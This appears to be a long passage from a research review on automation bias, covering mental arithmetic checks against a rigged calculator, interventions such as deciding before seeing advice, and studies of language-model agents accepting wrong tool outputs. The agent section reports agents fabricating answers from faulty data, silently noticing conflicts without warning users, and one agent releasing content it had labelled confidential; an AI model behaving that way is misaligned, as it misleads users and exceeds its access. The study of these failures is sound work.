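Some checks take only a few seconds of mental arithmetic, so they are worth doing even when errors are rare. Combining three of them would have let a person reject every wrong answer in the rigged-calculator studies, but there is little evidence that teaching people these checks makes them catch more machine errors. There is more direct evidence for changing how people work with a tool, for example by making them decide before they see its answer. But such changes take time and can lead people to reject correct results.

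### Checking the size

The most familiar check is to round the numbers and do the easier calculation. *Estimation techniques for arithmetic* (Levin, 1981) gives the example of 589 times 49.3, which becomes 600 times 50, or 30,000. Both numbers were rounded up, so the estimate should come down a little, say to 29,000. The exact answer is 29,037.7.

Rounding works less well with small numbers. Someone who rounds 14 times 14 to 10 times 10 expects about 100 and may reject the right answer, 196. Rounding also gives no clear limit on how far a correct answer can be from the estimate. For 1994 minus 1942, rounding to 1990 minus 1940 gives 50, so a wrong answer of 60 could easily pass.

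Bracketing means setting a lower and an upper limit for the answer. In Craghead's example, 465 times 87 must lie between 400 times 80 (32,000) and 500 times 90 (45,000). Any answer outside those limits is certainly wrong, so the user will reject a correct answer only if they make a slip. But the limits can be wide. In this example, an answer 20 percent below the correct 40,455 would still pass.

A user can get narrower limits by choosing nearby numbers that are easy to divide. For 6,766 ÷ 12, the answer must lie between 6,000 ÷ 12 = 500 and 7,200 ÷ 12 = 600, so 648 is wrong. It's safest to leave the 12 unchanged, because rounding a divisor up makes the result smaller. Someone who rounded both numbers up and calculated 7,000 ÷ 20 would get 350, which can't be an upper limit because the correct answer is about 564.

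A single limit is sometimes enough to catch a wrong result. Half of 0.9 must be less than 0.9, so the 3.45 that the rigged calculator displayed had to be wrong. Levin gives a similar example, in which someone adds ten prices of less than $1 each and the machine displays $110.40, though the total must be less than $10.

An order-of-magnitude check is cruder but works for awkward numbers. To check 0.0034 times 64,534, Levin writes each number as a fraction between 0.1 and 1 multiplied by a power of ten: 0.34 × 10⁻² and 0.64534 × 10⁵. The powers of ten multiply to 10³, and the two fractions multiply to less than 1, so the answer must be below 1,000. If the calculator displays 2,194.156 instead of the correct 219.4156, the user has probably misplaced a decimal point.

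The same reasoning gives a lower limit of 10, because two fractions of at least 0.1 multiply to at least 0.01. A display of 21.94156 would pass this check, although it is a tenth of the correct answer. For 6,766 divided by 12, the limits are 10 and 1,000. These limits rule out the 1,240 that students saw in the later calculator studies, but not the 648 in the first.

### Checking signs, digits and units

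Checking the size of an answer doesn't catch a wrong sign. The calculator's −63 for −9 times −7 has the right digits, so the only quick way to reject it is to apply the rule that two negatives multiply to a positive. People who misapply that rule will reject correct answers, as most students would have done with the negative value of −5.25².

Checking the last digit can catch errors that a size estimate misses. The answer to 1994 minus 1942 has to end in 2, which rules out both 60 and 114. Checking only whether the answer should be odd or even catches fewer errors. LaCour and colleagues suggest that students should have doubted 60 because it ends "in a 0 rather than an even number", but zero is even, so an odd-or-even check would not rule out 60. The last-digit check misses answers that are wrong by a multiple of ten, such as 42 or 62.

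Casting out nines uses all the digits. The user adds up the digits of each number, repeats this until one digit is left, and treats 9 as 0. The method works because a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by nine. To check the subtraction, the user adds the answer back to 1942 and compares the result with 1994:

- 1994 reduces to 5 (1 + 9 + 9 + 4 = 23, and 2 + 3 = 5), and 1942 reduces to 7.
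- The right answer, 52, also reduces to 7. Then 7 + 7 = 14, which reduces to 5, as it should.
- The wrong answer, 60, reduces to 6. Then 6 + 7 = 13, which reduces to 4, so 60 is wrong.

If wrong answers were random numbers, about one in ten would pass a last-digit check and about one in nine would pass casting out nines. But people tend to make particular kinds of mistakes, and casting out nines can't detect some of the most common ones. Swapping two digits or adding an extra zero doesn't change the sum of the digits, so if the right answer is 52, both 25 and 520 will pass.

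Casting out nines also needs exact answers. The correct quotient, rounded to 563.83, would fail the check because multiplying it by 12 gives 6,765.96 instead of 6,766.

Checking units can also catch mistakes in setting up a calculation, even when the arithmetic is correct. In the tuition problem, a student who divides $6,766 by the four classes gets $1,691.50 per class, but the question asks for dollars per credit hour. A nurse who needs 150 milligrams of a drug from a solution with 50 milligrams per millilitre should divide to get 3 millilitres. Multiplying gives 7,500 milligrams squared per millilitre, which is not a volume. Checking units doesn't help with the rigged calculator, because 648 and 563.83 are both in dollars per credit hour.

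### Working backwards

Checking with the inverse operation is slower but much more thorough. Adding 60 to 1942 gives 2002 instead of the original 1994, and multiplying 648 by 12 gives 7,776 instead of the original 6,766. The table shows which checks would expose four of the wrong answers if done correctly without the calculator.

| Check | 60 for 1994 − 1942 | 648 for 6,766 ÷ 12 | −63 for −9 × −7 | 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9 |
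|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of magnitude | no | no | no | yes |
| Bracketing | borderline | yes | no | yes |
| Sign | no | no | yes | no |
| Last digit | yes | no | no | no |
| Casting out nines | yes | yes, but also rejects 563.83 | no | yes |
| Units | no | no | no | no |
| Inverse operation | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Bracketing, checking the sign and checking the last digit together cover all four. Bracketing is borderline for the subtraction because the obvious upper limit, 2000 minus 1940, is exactly 60.

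To check a result, most people would probably do the inverse operation on the same calculator, but this can miss a consistent fault. On the problem with negative numbers, LaCour and colleagues' calculator reversed the sign of every answer. A student who checked the wrong answer, −63, by dividing it by −7 would have seen −9 instead of 9. Because −9 was the number the student started with, the check would have seemed to confirm the wrong answer.

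The same check would have made the fault more obvious on the subtraction problem. If the calculator had also added 15 percent to the sum of 60 and 1942, it would have displayed 2,302.

### Can people learn to estimate?

Most people can estimate by the time they leave primary school, at least with whole numbers. *The Development of Procedural and Conceptual Knowledge in Computational Estimation* (Lefevre, 1993) asked children and adults to estimate products. Few fourth-graders could do it, but most sixth- and eighth-graders gave reasonable estimates even for problems such as 45 times 164, and adults were even more accurate. So the undergraduates who accepted 648 could probably have estimated the answer if they had tried.

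Fractions and decimals are harder to estimate with. Craghead cites a national assessment in the United States where only 24 percent of 13-year-olds chose the right estimate for 12/13 plus 7/8, although both fractions are close to 1, and only 21 percent chose the right estimate for 3.04 times 5.3. This may be one reason why, with the two studies combined, fewer of LaCour and colleagues' students doubted 3.45 than −63.

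Many students also misunderstand what an estimate is for. According to Craghead, students who have to estimate often calculate the exact answer and then round it. That may earn marks in a test, but it doesn't help them check a calculator, because rounding 648 to 650 doesn't show whether 648 is right.

Lessons improve estimation. Craghead reports that students did significantly better after learning methods other than rounding, and that few students develop such methods on their own. Levin taught the basic skills with computer games. In one, children tried to hit a shark by judging its position on a line between two numbers. Within ten games, ten-year-olds went from random guesses to first guesses within about 3 percent.

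It is less clear whether people use these skills when nobody asks them to. *Towards Powerful Learning Environments for the Acquisition of Problem-Solving Skills* (De Corte, 1990) reviewed research on teaching general problem-solving methods. Students can learn these methods, but learning one in one subject doesn't automatically help them use it in another. A child who learns to estimate in mathematics lessons may not think to do it years later when using a spreadsheet.

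De Corte also describes the work of Alan Schoenfeld, who found that students often can't tell which of several methods suits a problem. Schoenfeld therefore taught college students the methods as part of a plan that ends with verifying the solution. People could have the same difficulty with plausibility checks, since someone who knows all of them still has to realise that the last digit is the thing to check in a subtraction.

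*Learning to Solve Mathematical Application Problems* reports an experiment in which four fifth-grade classes learned a set of methods, including checking, within an overall strategy, while seven other classes had their usual lessons. The new lessons improved several aspects of the children's problem solving, but the children learned all the methods together, so the result doesn't show how much checking contributed.

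None of these studies tested whether people who had learned to estimate caught more of a machine's errors. Reys's project comes closest, but it evaluated how its estimation lessons affected students' skill and methods. LaCour and colleagues cite that project and De Corte and Somers's 1982 experiment with sixth-graders, but they don't link either one's lessons to catching a calculator's errors.

LaCour and colleagues found that more numerate students were more suspicious, which is more encouraging about the value of knowledge in general. But numerate students may differ from others in many ways, and teaching someone to estimate may not give them the other advantages numerate students have.

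### Deciding before seeing the answer

A tool can make people estimate before they see its answer. Berry and Malcolm (2012) presented a calculator app for schools that displays the result only after the student has entered a reasonable estimate.

The app needs the right answer to judge whether an estimate is reasonable. If a silent fault gave it a wrong answer, it could reject good estimates and train the student to guess that wrong answer. Estimating is also not enough by itself, since the skilled estimators Craghead describes usually still believed the rigged calculator.

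*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether people rely less on wrong advice if the tool's design makes them think first. In the study, 199 online participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had few. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and what to use instead, but it picked the wrong ingredient to replace in a quarter of the meals.

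Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation and in some cases a note about the AI's confidence. Others used one of three designs called cognitive forcing functions. In the first, participants decided on their own, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. A comparison group had no AI.

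| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Three forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs prevented about a quarter of the cases in which people followed wrong advice. But when the AI's advice about a meal was wrong, people who used these designs still did much worse than people without AI.

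Accuracy on the meals with wrong AI suggestions rose by 19 percentage points, but overall accuracy rose by only one. Those meals made up a quarter of the total, so on their own they would have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. This implies that people did about five points worse when the AI was right. That drop is a rough estimate of how much accuracy they lost by rejecting correct suggestions, since the averages are too imprecise to give an exact figure.

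If those figures held for other tools, the forcing designs would improve accuracy only when the tool was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. For a more reliable tool, they would cause more mistakes than they prevented. They could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice did much more damage than ignoring right advice.

The forcing designs also take time. If one suggestion in four is wrong, a 30-second wait before each suggestion adds up to two minutes of waiting per wrong suggestion. If the wait makes people follow wrong advice 16 percentage points less often, preventing one mistake takes about 12 minutes of waiting. With a tool that is wrong once in a thousand times, it would take about 52 hours.

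The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than the other two. They may also work for different reasons. Someone who never clicks the button can't be misled by the suggestion, but can't benefit from it either. It is unclear why waiting would help, since a four-second delay made no difference with the rigged calculator. Perhaps 30 seconds is long enough for people to get bored and start working on the problem.

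In *What is Human in Judgment?*, people made their own decision before seeing advice, and they seldom switched to follow wrong advice. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell whether deciding first was the reason.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the forcing designs mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, as measured by a short questionnaire. This holds for fully correct choices, which required picking both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct choices rose from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy such thinking, and from 3 to 6 percent among the rest. The share of choices with the right ingredient to remove rose by similar amounts in the two groups, from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent. The designs therefore helped both groups notice the AI's mistake, though people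 who enjoy effortful thinking more often went on to pick the best replacement.

Participants rated the forcing designs somewhat more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.64 for the simpler designs. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. A more serious obstacle is that people using a tool at work can often turn such a feature off, or enter any answer to see the suggestion.

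### Meeting failures in training

People may need to see a tool fail to get better at catching its wrong results. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others were only told that this might happen.

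Participants who had experienced missed alarms monitored the process more carefully and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the others did, and they were just as likely to follow a wrong one (a commission error). They seem to have learned to doubt the alarm but not the aid as a whole. With only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on commission errors.

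Skitka's flight simulator training, which only described the errors, showed the opposite pattern, reducing commission errors but not omission errors. A description may be enough to make someone question an instruction in front of them. Continuing to watch the gauges when nothing seems to be happening is harder, and a warning before the session may not help much with that.

These results are a little more hopeful than the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Both experiments reduced one kind of error, though neither eliminated it. The review also found that practice alone does not cure complacency, which makes sense if the automation works properly in most practice sessions.

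Studies of calculators and AI assistants suggest that people learn little from errors that nobody points out. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, participants who received feedback on each question followed fewer wrong answers, though they were also paid. Trainers who deliberately introduce failures should therefore point out the ones that trainees miss.

If trainers plant failures far more often than the real tool fails, trainees may overestimate its error rate and reject too many correct outputs. Bahner and colleagues' result suggests that practice with missed alarms does little to prepare people for wrong diagnoses, so trainers should at least plant the kind of failure they want people to catch.

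### Having to answer for the result

People may check more carefully if they expect to justify their decisions. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

Whether people check a result probably depends on what they are held accountable for. A nurse who is accountable for giving the right dose has a reason to check the computer's figure. But if the nurse has to write an explanation only when departing from that figure, following it is easiest. That requirement looks like a safeguard, but it could lead nurses to accept the computer's figure more often.

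### A second checker

A second person helps only if they catch errors the first one misses. In Panko's spreadsheet experiment, individuals found 63 percent of the errors on average, and teams of three found 83 percent. That is slightly less than the 86 percent that two people would have found if their misses had been independent.

One simple explanation is that some errors are almost impossible for anyone to spot. Suppose 15 percent of the errors were like this, and each person had a 74 percent chance of finding any of the others. An individual would then find 63 percent of all the errors and a team of three would find about 84 percent, close to what Panko observed. A team of ten would find no more than 85 percent. Team discussion could also explain the shortfall, for example if members talked each other out of errors they had found. If the first explanation is right, the money for a fourth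 inspector would be better spent on a different method, such as rebuilding the calculation from the original data.

Adding a second person may not reduce errors when both people rely on the same automated aid. Pairs in Skitka's flight simulator made about as many errors as individuals, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias can affect teams. Similarly, two clerks who check an invoice with the same faulty spreadsheet would agree with each other and become more confident as a result.

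The second checker should therefore work from the source data, without seeing the first result and preferably with another tool. This at least doubles the labour. Someone also has to resolve the disagreements, some of which will come from the second checker's mistakes.

### Ranking the remedies

The remedies below are ordered by how directly researchers have shown that each one reduces the acceptance of wrong outputs, not by how large the benefit might be.

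1. **Thinking before seeing the advice.** Buçinca and colleagues randomly assigned people to different designs and measured how often they followed wrong advice. The main weaknesses are that the experiment combined three designs and that overall accuracy did not improve.
2. **Asking what the number means.** Real-world wording made students much more suspicious of the rigged calculator in two studies. However, it helped only with very large errors, and the researchers supplied the wording. People who have to remind themselves what a number stands for may benefit less.
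3. **A second, independent checker.** Teams clearly found more spreadsheet errors than individuals did. The benefit disappeared in the flight simulator, where both people relied on the same aid and one of them had another task.
4. **Accountability.** The evidence is a laboratory experiment with students, who had much less at stake than professionals usually do.
5. **Meeting failures in training.** Bahner and colleagues' experiment was small, and the training reduced only omission errors.
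6. **Lessons in estimation.** Lessons make people better at estimating, but there is no direct evidence that they make people catch more wrong outputs. Estimation still has the lowest cost of the six. Anyone who already knows how to do it can check 6,766 ÷ 12 in a few seconds, without a colleague or a redesigned tool.

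## How often do language-model agents accept wrong tool outputs?

Agents often accept wrong tool outputs, even on problems they can solve without the tool. When Yang and colleagues gave 14 models a code executor that returned wrong numbers, the models gave those numbers as their final answers in an average of 35.5 percent of cases when the errors were small and 24.5 percent when they were large. Models differed widely, with one accepting 5 percent of the small errors and another accepting 60 percent.

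### A broken calculator in 2024

In 2024, Sun and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, on 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7). Each prompt included a calculator result that the researchers had altered by replacing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. Accuracy fell as much as 47 percent below the models' best accuracy without the calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it.

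The models were better at judging results than at correcting them. With the simplest prompt, GPT-3.5 solved 23 percent of the problems when the calculator's result was wrong. But when it only had to accept or reject results, half of which were right, it chose correctly 79 percent of the time. To score that high, it must have rejected at least 58 percent of the wrong results, so it recognised many errors that it failed to correct.

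The models in this test were given the calculator's output in the prompt instead of calling the calculator themselves. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters a lot.

### Wrong numbers from a code executor

Yang and colleagues (September 2026) also used 300 arithmetic problems, 50 each of addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. The agent wrote a short program, the executor ran it, and the agent reported the result to three decimal places.

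To change the results, the researchers drew a percentage p for each problem, calculated r = 1 + p/100, and either multiplied or divided every number the program printed by r. In half of the problems they also flipped the sign. For example, if the right answer is 52 and p is 15, the executor returns 59.8 or 45.2, or one of these with a minus sign.

For small errors, p ranged from 1 to 100 percent, and about half the values were below 10 percent. For large errors, p ranged from 101 to 10,000 percent, which made the result 2 to 101 times too large or too small.

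As with the rigged calculator, repeating the calculation gave the same wrong number. But an agent could have exposed the fault by printing a number it already knew. With p at 15, a program written to print 100 might return 115.

The table shows the results for seven of the models and the average for all 14.

| Model | No-tool accuracy | Adoption rate, small errors | Adoption rate, large errors | Override rate, small errors |
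|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 91.1% | 19.2% | 9.8% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.4% | 20.4% | 5.8% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 68.8% | 37.9% | 20.4% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.3% | 48.4% | 37.6% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 54.7% | 60.2% |
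| Average of all 14 models | 85.3% | 35.5% | 24.5% | 33.5% |

The models' inability to do the arithmetic explains little of why they accepted wrong outputs. On average they solved 85.3 percent of the problems without the tool, and the override rate was almost as high as the adoption rate. GPT-5.4 nano and Muse Glimmer solved about as many problems as each other without the tool, but GPT-5.4 nano accepted twelve times as many small errors.

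The agents had good reasons to use the executor. The prompt included an instruction to use it, and correct outputs improved their accuracy. Yang and colleagues also tested six of the models with correct outputs, and these models got 99.8 percent of the problems right, compared with about 86 percent without the executor. The same six accepted 40.2 percent of the small errors. Even if they had solved every problem on which they rejected the wrong number, they would have been more accurate without the executor once more than about 35 percent of its outputs were wrong.

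The 35.5 percent average also combines two very different results. The models accepted 56.3 percent of wrong numbers that had the right sign, but only 14.7 percent of those that had the wrong sign. Most agents thus caught the more obvious errors, but GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accepted every small error in a logarithm, including those with the wrong sign.

The kind of calculation also mattered, with the models accepting 13 percent of small errors in addition, 43 percent in multiplication and 57 percent in logarithms. They probably trusted their own arithmetic more on sums than on logarithms, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the rates were almost the same when Yang and colleagues counted only the problems that each model had solved alone.

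Yang and colleagues also gave the six models the same wrong numbers without a tool call. Adoption fell from 40.2 percent to 1.8 percent when the user stated the number, and to 3.8 percent when the number appeared under a heading that marked it as context. Adoption therefore depended on how the number was presented.

One explanation is that models don't work out the answer themselves after handing the calculation to a tool, whereas without a tool they have to. The comparison can't confirm this, because the agents' instructions and access to tools also differed. Whatever the cause, putting a wrong result in the prompt may give a poor estimate of how the same model behaves as an agent.

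Agents also accepted wrong numbers when the calculation was part of a word problem. Yang and colleagues tested seven models on 871 such problems. The models accepted 21.5 percent of small errors on average, with individual rates from 2 to 36 percent. This test did not include flipped signs, which had made many of the earlier errors easy to reject.

### Wrong search results and summaries

Agents accepted wrong search results more often than wrong calculations. Yang and colleagues asked 418 factual questions and had another model rewrite the search results to support a wrong answer. For the question "Who is chancellor of Germany?", for example, the results might support the former chancellor Olaf Scholz, an invented person called Teslan Fengrave, or the number 11.

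Agents adopted 68.0 percent of plausible wrong answers, 36.9 percent of invented or absurd ones, and 12.6 percent of answers that belonged to an unrelated question. The override rate for plausible answers was 56.4 percent.

The override rate was 54 percent for questions whose answers never change, nearly the same as the 56 percent for questions whose answers change quickly. The possibility that a fact has changed is often a good reason to believe a search result over memory, but it doesn't apply to the first group. All 14 models correctly answered without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading the altered results, several answered Albert II, a monkey that had flown on an earlier rocket but never reached orbit.

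These rates probably overstate how often agents would accept one wrong web page. The researchers removed the right answer from the search results wherever they detected it, so an agent could check the results only against its own memory. In an ordinary search, some of the other pages would usually give the right answer.

Agents can also have another model, called a sub-agent, read for them. In this test, the sub-agent returned a five-sentence summary of a paper or novel, but not the text. One altered summary said that *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most language models, used convolution instead of attention. When a false claim replaced the true one, the agents repeated it 40.1 percent of the time, and the override rate was 26.8 percent. They were more likely to repeat false claims about papers published after their training than about famous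 older ones.

Adoption was much higher, at 94.7 percent, when agents answered multiple-choice questions about long texts using a sub-agent's report. The override rate was 91.9 percent, but some of the right answers the models gave up were lucky guesses. They got only 40 percent of the questions right without the report, and they could have got 25 percent by guessing.

Yang and colleagues repeated the search test with four stronger models, using 90 of the questions and plausible wrong answers:

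| Model | No-tool accuracy | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

The stronger models accepted fewer wrong answers than the average of the 14, but they still accepted about half. Their override rates are imprecise because each is based only on questions that the model answered correctly in a single attempt and was then shown a wrong answer to. For Claude Sonnet 5, the true rate could plausibly be from 14 to 55 percent. These four models did not take the code executor test, so their results don't show how often they would accept a wrong calculation.

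Errors from two tools can also combine. In another test, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They got more than 98 percent of the answers right when both tools worked, but 20 to 26 percent when both returned wrong outputs.

### When a tool repeats a model's own mistake

A wrong tool output is more persuasive if the model might have made the same mistake itself. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) studied this in twelve open-weight models from four families. Nine of the models took the full set of arithmetic tests.

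Kawada and Kellis measured separately whether a model can solve an arithmetic problem alone, whether it can judge a proposed answer, and whether it uses that answer when a tool or user supplies it. One of their examples is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. If a calculator reported 137, the answer would pass a last-digit check, while 138 would fail it.

The researchers first recorded how likely the model was to give each possible answer without help. They then described the effect of a tool output with an equation, which in simplified form is:

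odds after = (odds before)^w × k

The odds compare the wrong answer with the right one. k measures how much the tool output shifts the odds toward the wrong answer, and w is the weight of the model's earlier view. An ideal reasoner would have w = 1.

For example, suppose a model alone is ten times as likely to answer 127 as 137, and the calculator's report multiplies the odds of 137 by 20. With a weight of 1, the model becomes twice as likely to answer 137 as 127. With a weight of 0.4, it becomes eight times as likely, because the lower weight greatly reduces the model's original odds in favor of 127.

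The nine models gave their earlier views a weight of between 0.20 and 0.65. The weight was lower in every model when the wrong answer came from a tool than when it came from a user, and in one small model, Gemma 4 E4B, it was zero after a tool output. All nine models accepted a wrong number more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" it than when the user only claimed to believe it.

Kawada and Kellis also compared how often each model accepted the wrong answer it gave most often by itself with how often it accepted similar wrong answers it had not given. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own usual mistake 65 percent of the time and the other wrong answers 6 percent of the time. Two large Llama models accepted their own usual mistakes 99 percent of the time and the other wrong answers about 65 percent of the time. This is a particular worry when the tool is another language model, because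 similar models may make similar mistakes, and a sub-agent could then confirm errors it was meant to catch.

A wrong output that is close to the right answer can help a model on hard problems and harm it on easy ones. On problems the models were almost certain to solve alone, such an output cut their accuracy from 100 to 41 percent. On problems they almost never solved alone, it raised their accuracy from 0.4 to 16 percent, perhaps because it gave them a rough idea of where to look.

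The models also tended to accept wrong products more readily if the last digit was right. This pattern was weaker for divisions, where the last digit is hard to work out. However, the models had often assigned those numbers a higher probability before they received the tool output. When Kawada and Kellis compared numbers to which a model had assigned about the same probability, they found the strongest evidence of a separate check of the last digit in only three models.

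### Noticing a conflict without acting on it

Agents that accept a wrong output rarely warn the user that something might be wrong. In Yang and colleagues' search and code executor tests, 4.2 percent of the final answers that contained the wrong content included a warning. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which warned the user in 53 percent of the searches where it accepted a wrong answer. Without that model, the rate was 1.5 percent.

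Agents sometimes notice a problem without telling the user. The two Qwen models that often wrote down the right value before reporting the code executor's wrong one did something similar with search results. Their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 50 and 59 percent of the searches where they accepted the wrong answer, but only one of their 1,401 final answers in those searches warned the user.

These figures have two weaknesses. The model that classified the reasoning also counted remarks about matters such as rounding and formatting as conflicts. Yang and colleagues analysed only runs in which the agent accepted the wrong output, so the figures don't show how often noticing a conflict leads an agent to reject the output. Noticing a conflict probably does lead to rejection sometimes, since both Qwen models accepted fewer small errors with reasoning than without it.

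The agents' other behaviour suggests that they noticed problems. Nearly every model called the code executor more often when it returned wrong outputs. In three models, the researchers could also tell right outputs from wrong ones almost perfectly from the model's internal activity just after the first tool call.

But a model can contain information that doesn't affect its answer. Kawada and Kellis found internal signals in a Llama model and a Gemma model that reflected whether a proposed answer was valid. When they changed these signals, the Gemma model's answers shifted, but the Llama model's hardly did.

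Kawada and Kellis's most striking result comes from logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to make each letter true or false so that every condition holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but anyone can check one by going through the list.

Eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90 percent of wrong solutions when they only had to judge them and could write out their working. The models then received the same solutions as tool outputs or user suggestions and were asked to solve the puzzles. They adopted 93 to 100 percent of the wrong solutions they had rejected as judges. Qwen3 32B rejected every wrong solution in the first task and adopted every one in the second.

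The models judged and used each solution in separate conversations, so they had no record of rejecting a solution when they submitted its answer. They could check the solutions but apparently didn't when asked to produce an answer. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the Qwen models expressed doubt and gave the wrong answer in the same run.

Kawada and Kellis found a similar but less uniform pattern in physics and molecular biology problems. Models adopted 42 to 99 percent of the wrong answers they had earlier rejected, depending on the model and the type of problem. Ten of the twelve models typically did little work before accepting a wrong answer, using no more than 33 of the 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) available for working.

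Newer models also continue with tasks after a tool output gives them a reason to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, stop when they should not carry out a task. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only in a tool output. Agents had already received that output in 74 percent of the cases where they failed to stop on these tasks.

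This test included one group of tasks with problems close to silent faults, although many of its other problems were not silent. In each of these tasks, two sources contradicted each other. For example, a file's metadata gave its version as 2024, while the official register listed 2025. Each task was paired with one that had no contradiction, and an agent passed the pair only if it stopped in the first and went ahead in the second. The models passed 28 percent of these pairs on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 40 percent.

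An agent may overlook a contradiction it has received, so the 74 percent does not measure how often agents noticed one. But in some runs the agent clearly did notice. GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, and then gave the user the protected content.

### Incomplete data

In other cases, agents seem not to notice the fault. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama models. The researchers introduced nine kinds of fault. Most of these, such as a denied permission or a locked database, produced an error message.

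Across 2,100 runs with faults, the agents gave the right answer in 19 to 68 percent of runs, depending on the model. In 6 to 26 percent, they stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact, which Kaynar and colleagues call fabrication. In the rest, they either reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

Fabrication also includes cases where the agent accepted no wrong output, such as when it invents a figure after a tool denies it access. The experiment's two silent faults are more relevant here. Agents fabricated answers in 38 percent of runs when a tool returned only part of the data, and in 16 percent when it returned corrupted data. In one run, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half of the rows.

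The 38 percent figure probably understates how often incomplete data leads agents to fabricate answers. In about a third of the runs in that group, the agent never triggered the fault or the fault changed nothing. If all the fabricated answers came from the remaining runs, the rate in those runs was about 56 percent.

Kaynar and colleagues call the cause silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data as soon as it sees them and bases its answer on them. In 91 percent of runs with a silent fault, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. Repeating it would not have helped much because these faults persisted, but the agent could have found the missing data another way.

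A test of this explanation kept the tasks the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35 percent of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 20 percent when it returned an empty result, and 16 percent when it reported that the data was unavailable. The misleading data therefore accounts for roughly 19 of the 35 percentage points, and the agents might have made up an answer anyway in the remaining 16. The split varied greatly between models. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 25 percent of runs with partial data and in none where the tool reported that the data was unavailable, while the smaller Llama model did so in 37 percent of runs with partial data and 33 percent with unavailable data.

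## Do agents err more or less often than people?

On simple sums with small errors, agents probably accept wrong outputs less often than the students with the rigged calculator did. It is hard to tell for larger errors and other tasks, because no study seems to have given people and language models the same faulty tool on the same problems.

The closest comparison gave people and models the same questions, but it did not involve a faulty tool. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) took 90 questions from an earlier experiment in which 50 people saw only the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on the complete answer or look it up themselves. When the opening sounded confident, people relied on the AI's answer 83 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the subject. Given the same choice, one small Qwen model relied on it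 0 to 30 percent of the time, while Phi 3.5, another small model, did so 86 to 99.5 percent of the time. In a second version with mostly larger models, even the closest match to the human rates was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. These models are old, so their rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the rates vary too much between models to treat any one model as typical.

### The students and the agents side by side

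The table indirectly compares LaCour and colleagues' students, who used a calculator, with the agents that Yang and colleagues tested with a faulty code executor. It gives the share of students who showed no sign of suspicion and how often the agents, across 14 models, adopted wrong results. Small errors added 15 percent to the calculator's answers and changed the code executor's results by 1 to 100 percent. Large errors added 120 percent to the calculator's answers and changed the code executor's results by 101 to 10,000 percent.

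| | Small errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Students, no suspicion: 1994 − 1942 | 79% | 39% (45% with a prize) |
| Students, no suspicion: 6,766 ÷ 12 | 93% | 85% (70% with a prize) |
| Agents, adoption: all problems | 35.5% | 24.5% |
| Agents, adoption: sign preserved | 56.3% | at most 49% |
| Agents, adoption: addition, sign preserved | 20.5% | not reported |
| Agents, adoption: multiplication, sign preserved | 64.4% | not reported |

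Half of the large errors reversed the sign, but Yang and colleagues don't report how often agents accepted those separately. If agents rejected all of them, they accepted 49 percent of the other large errors.

### Why the rows don't match

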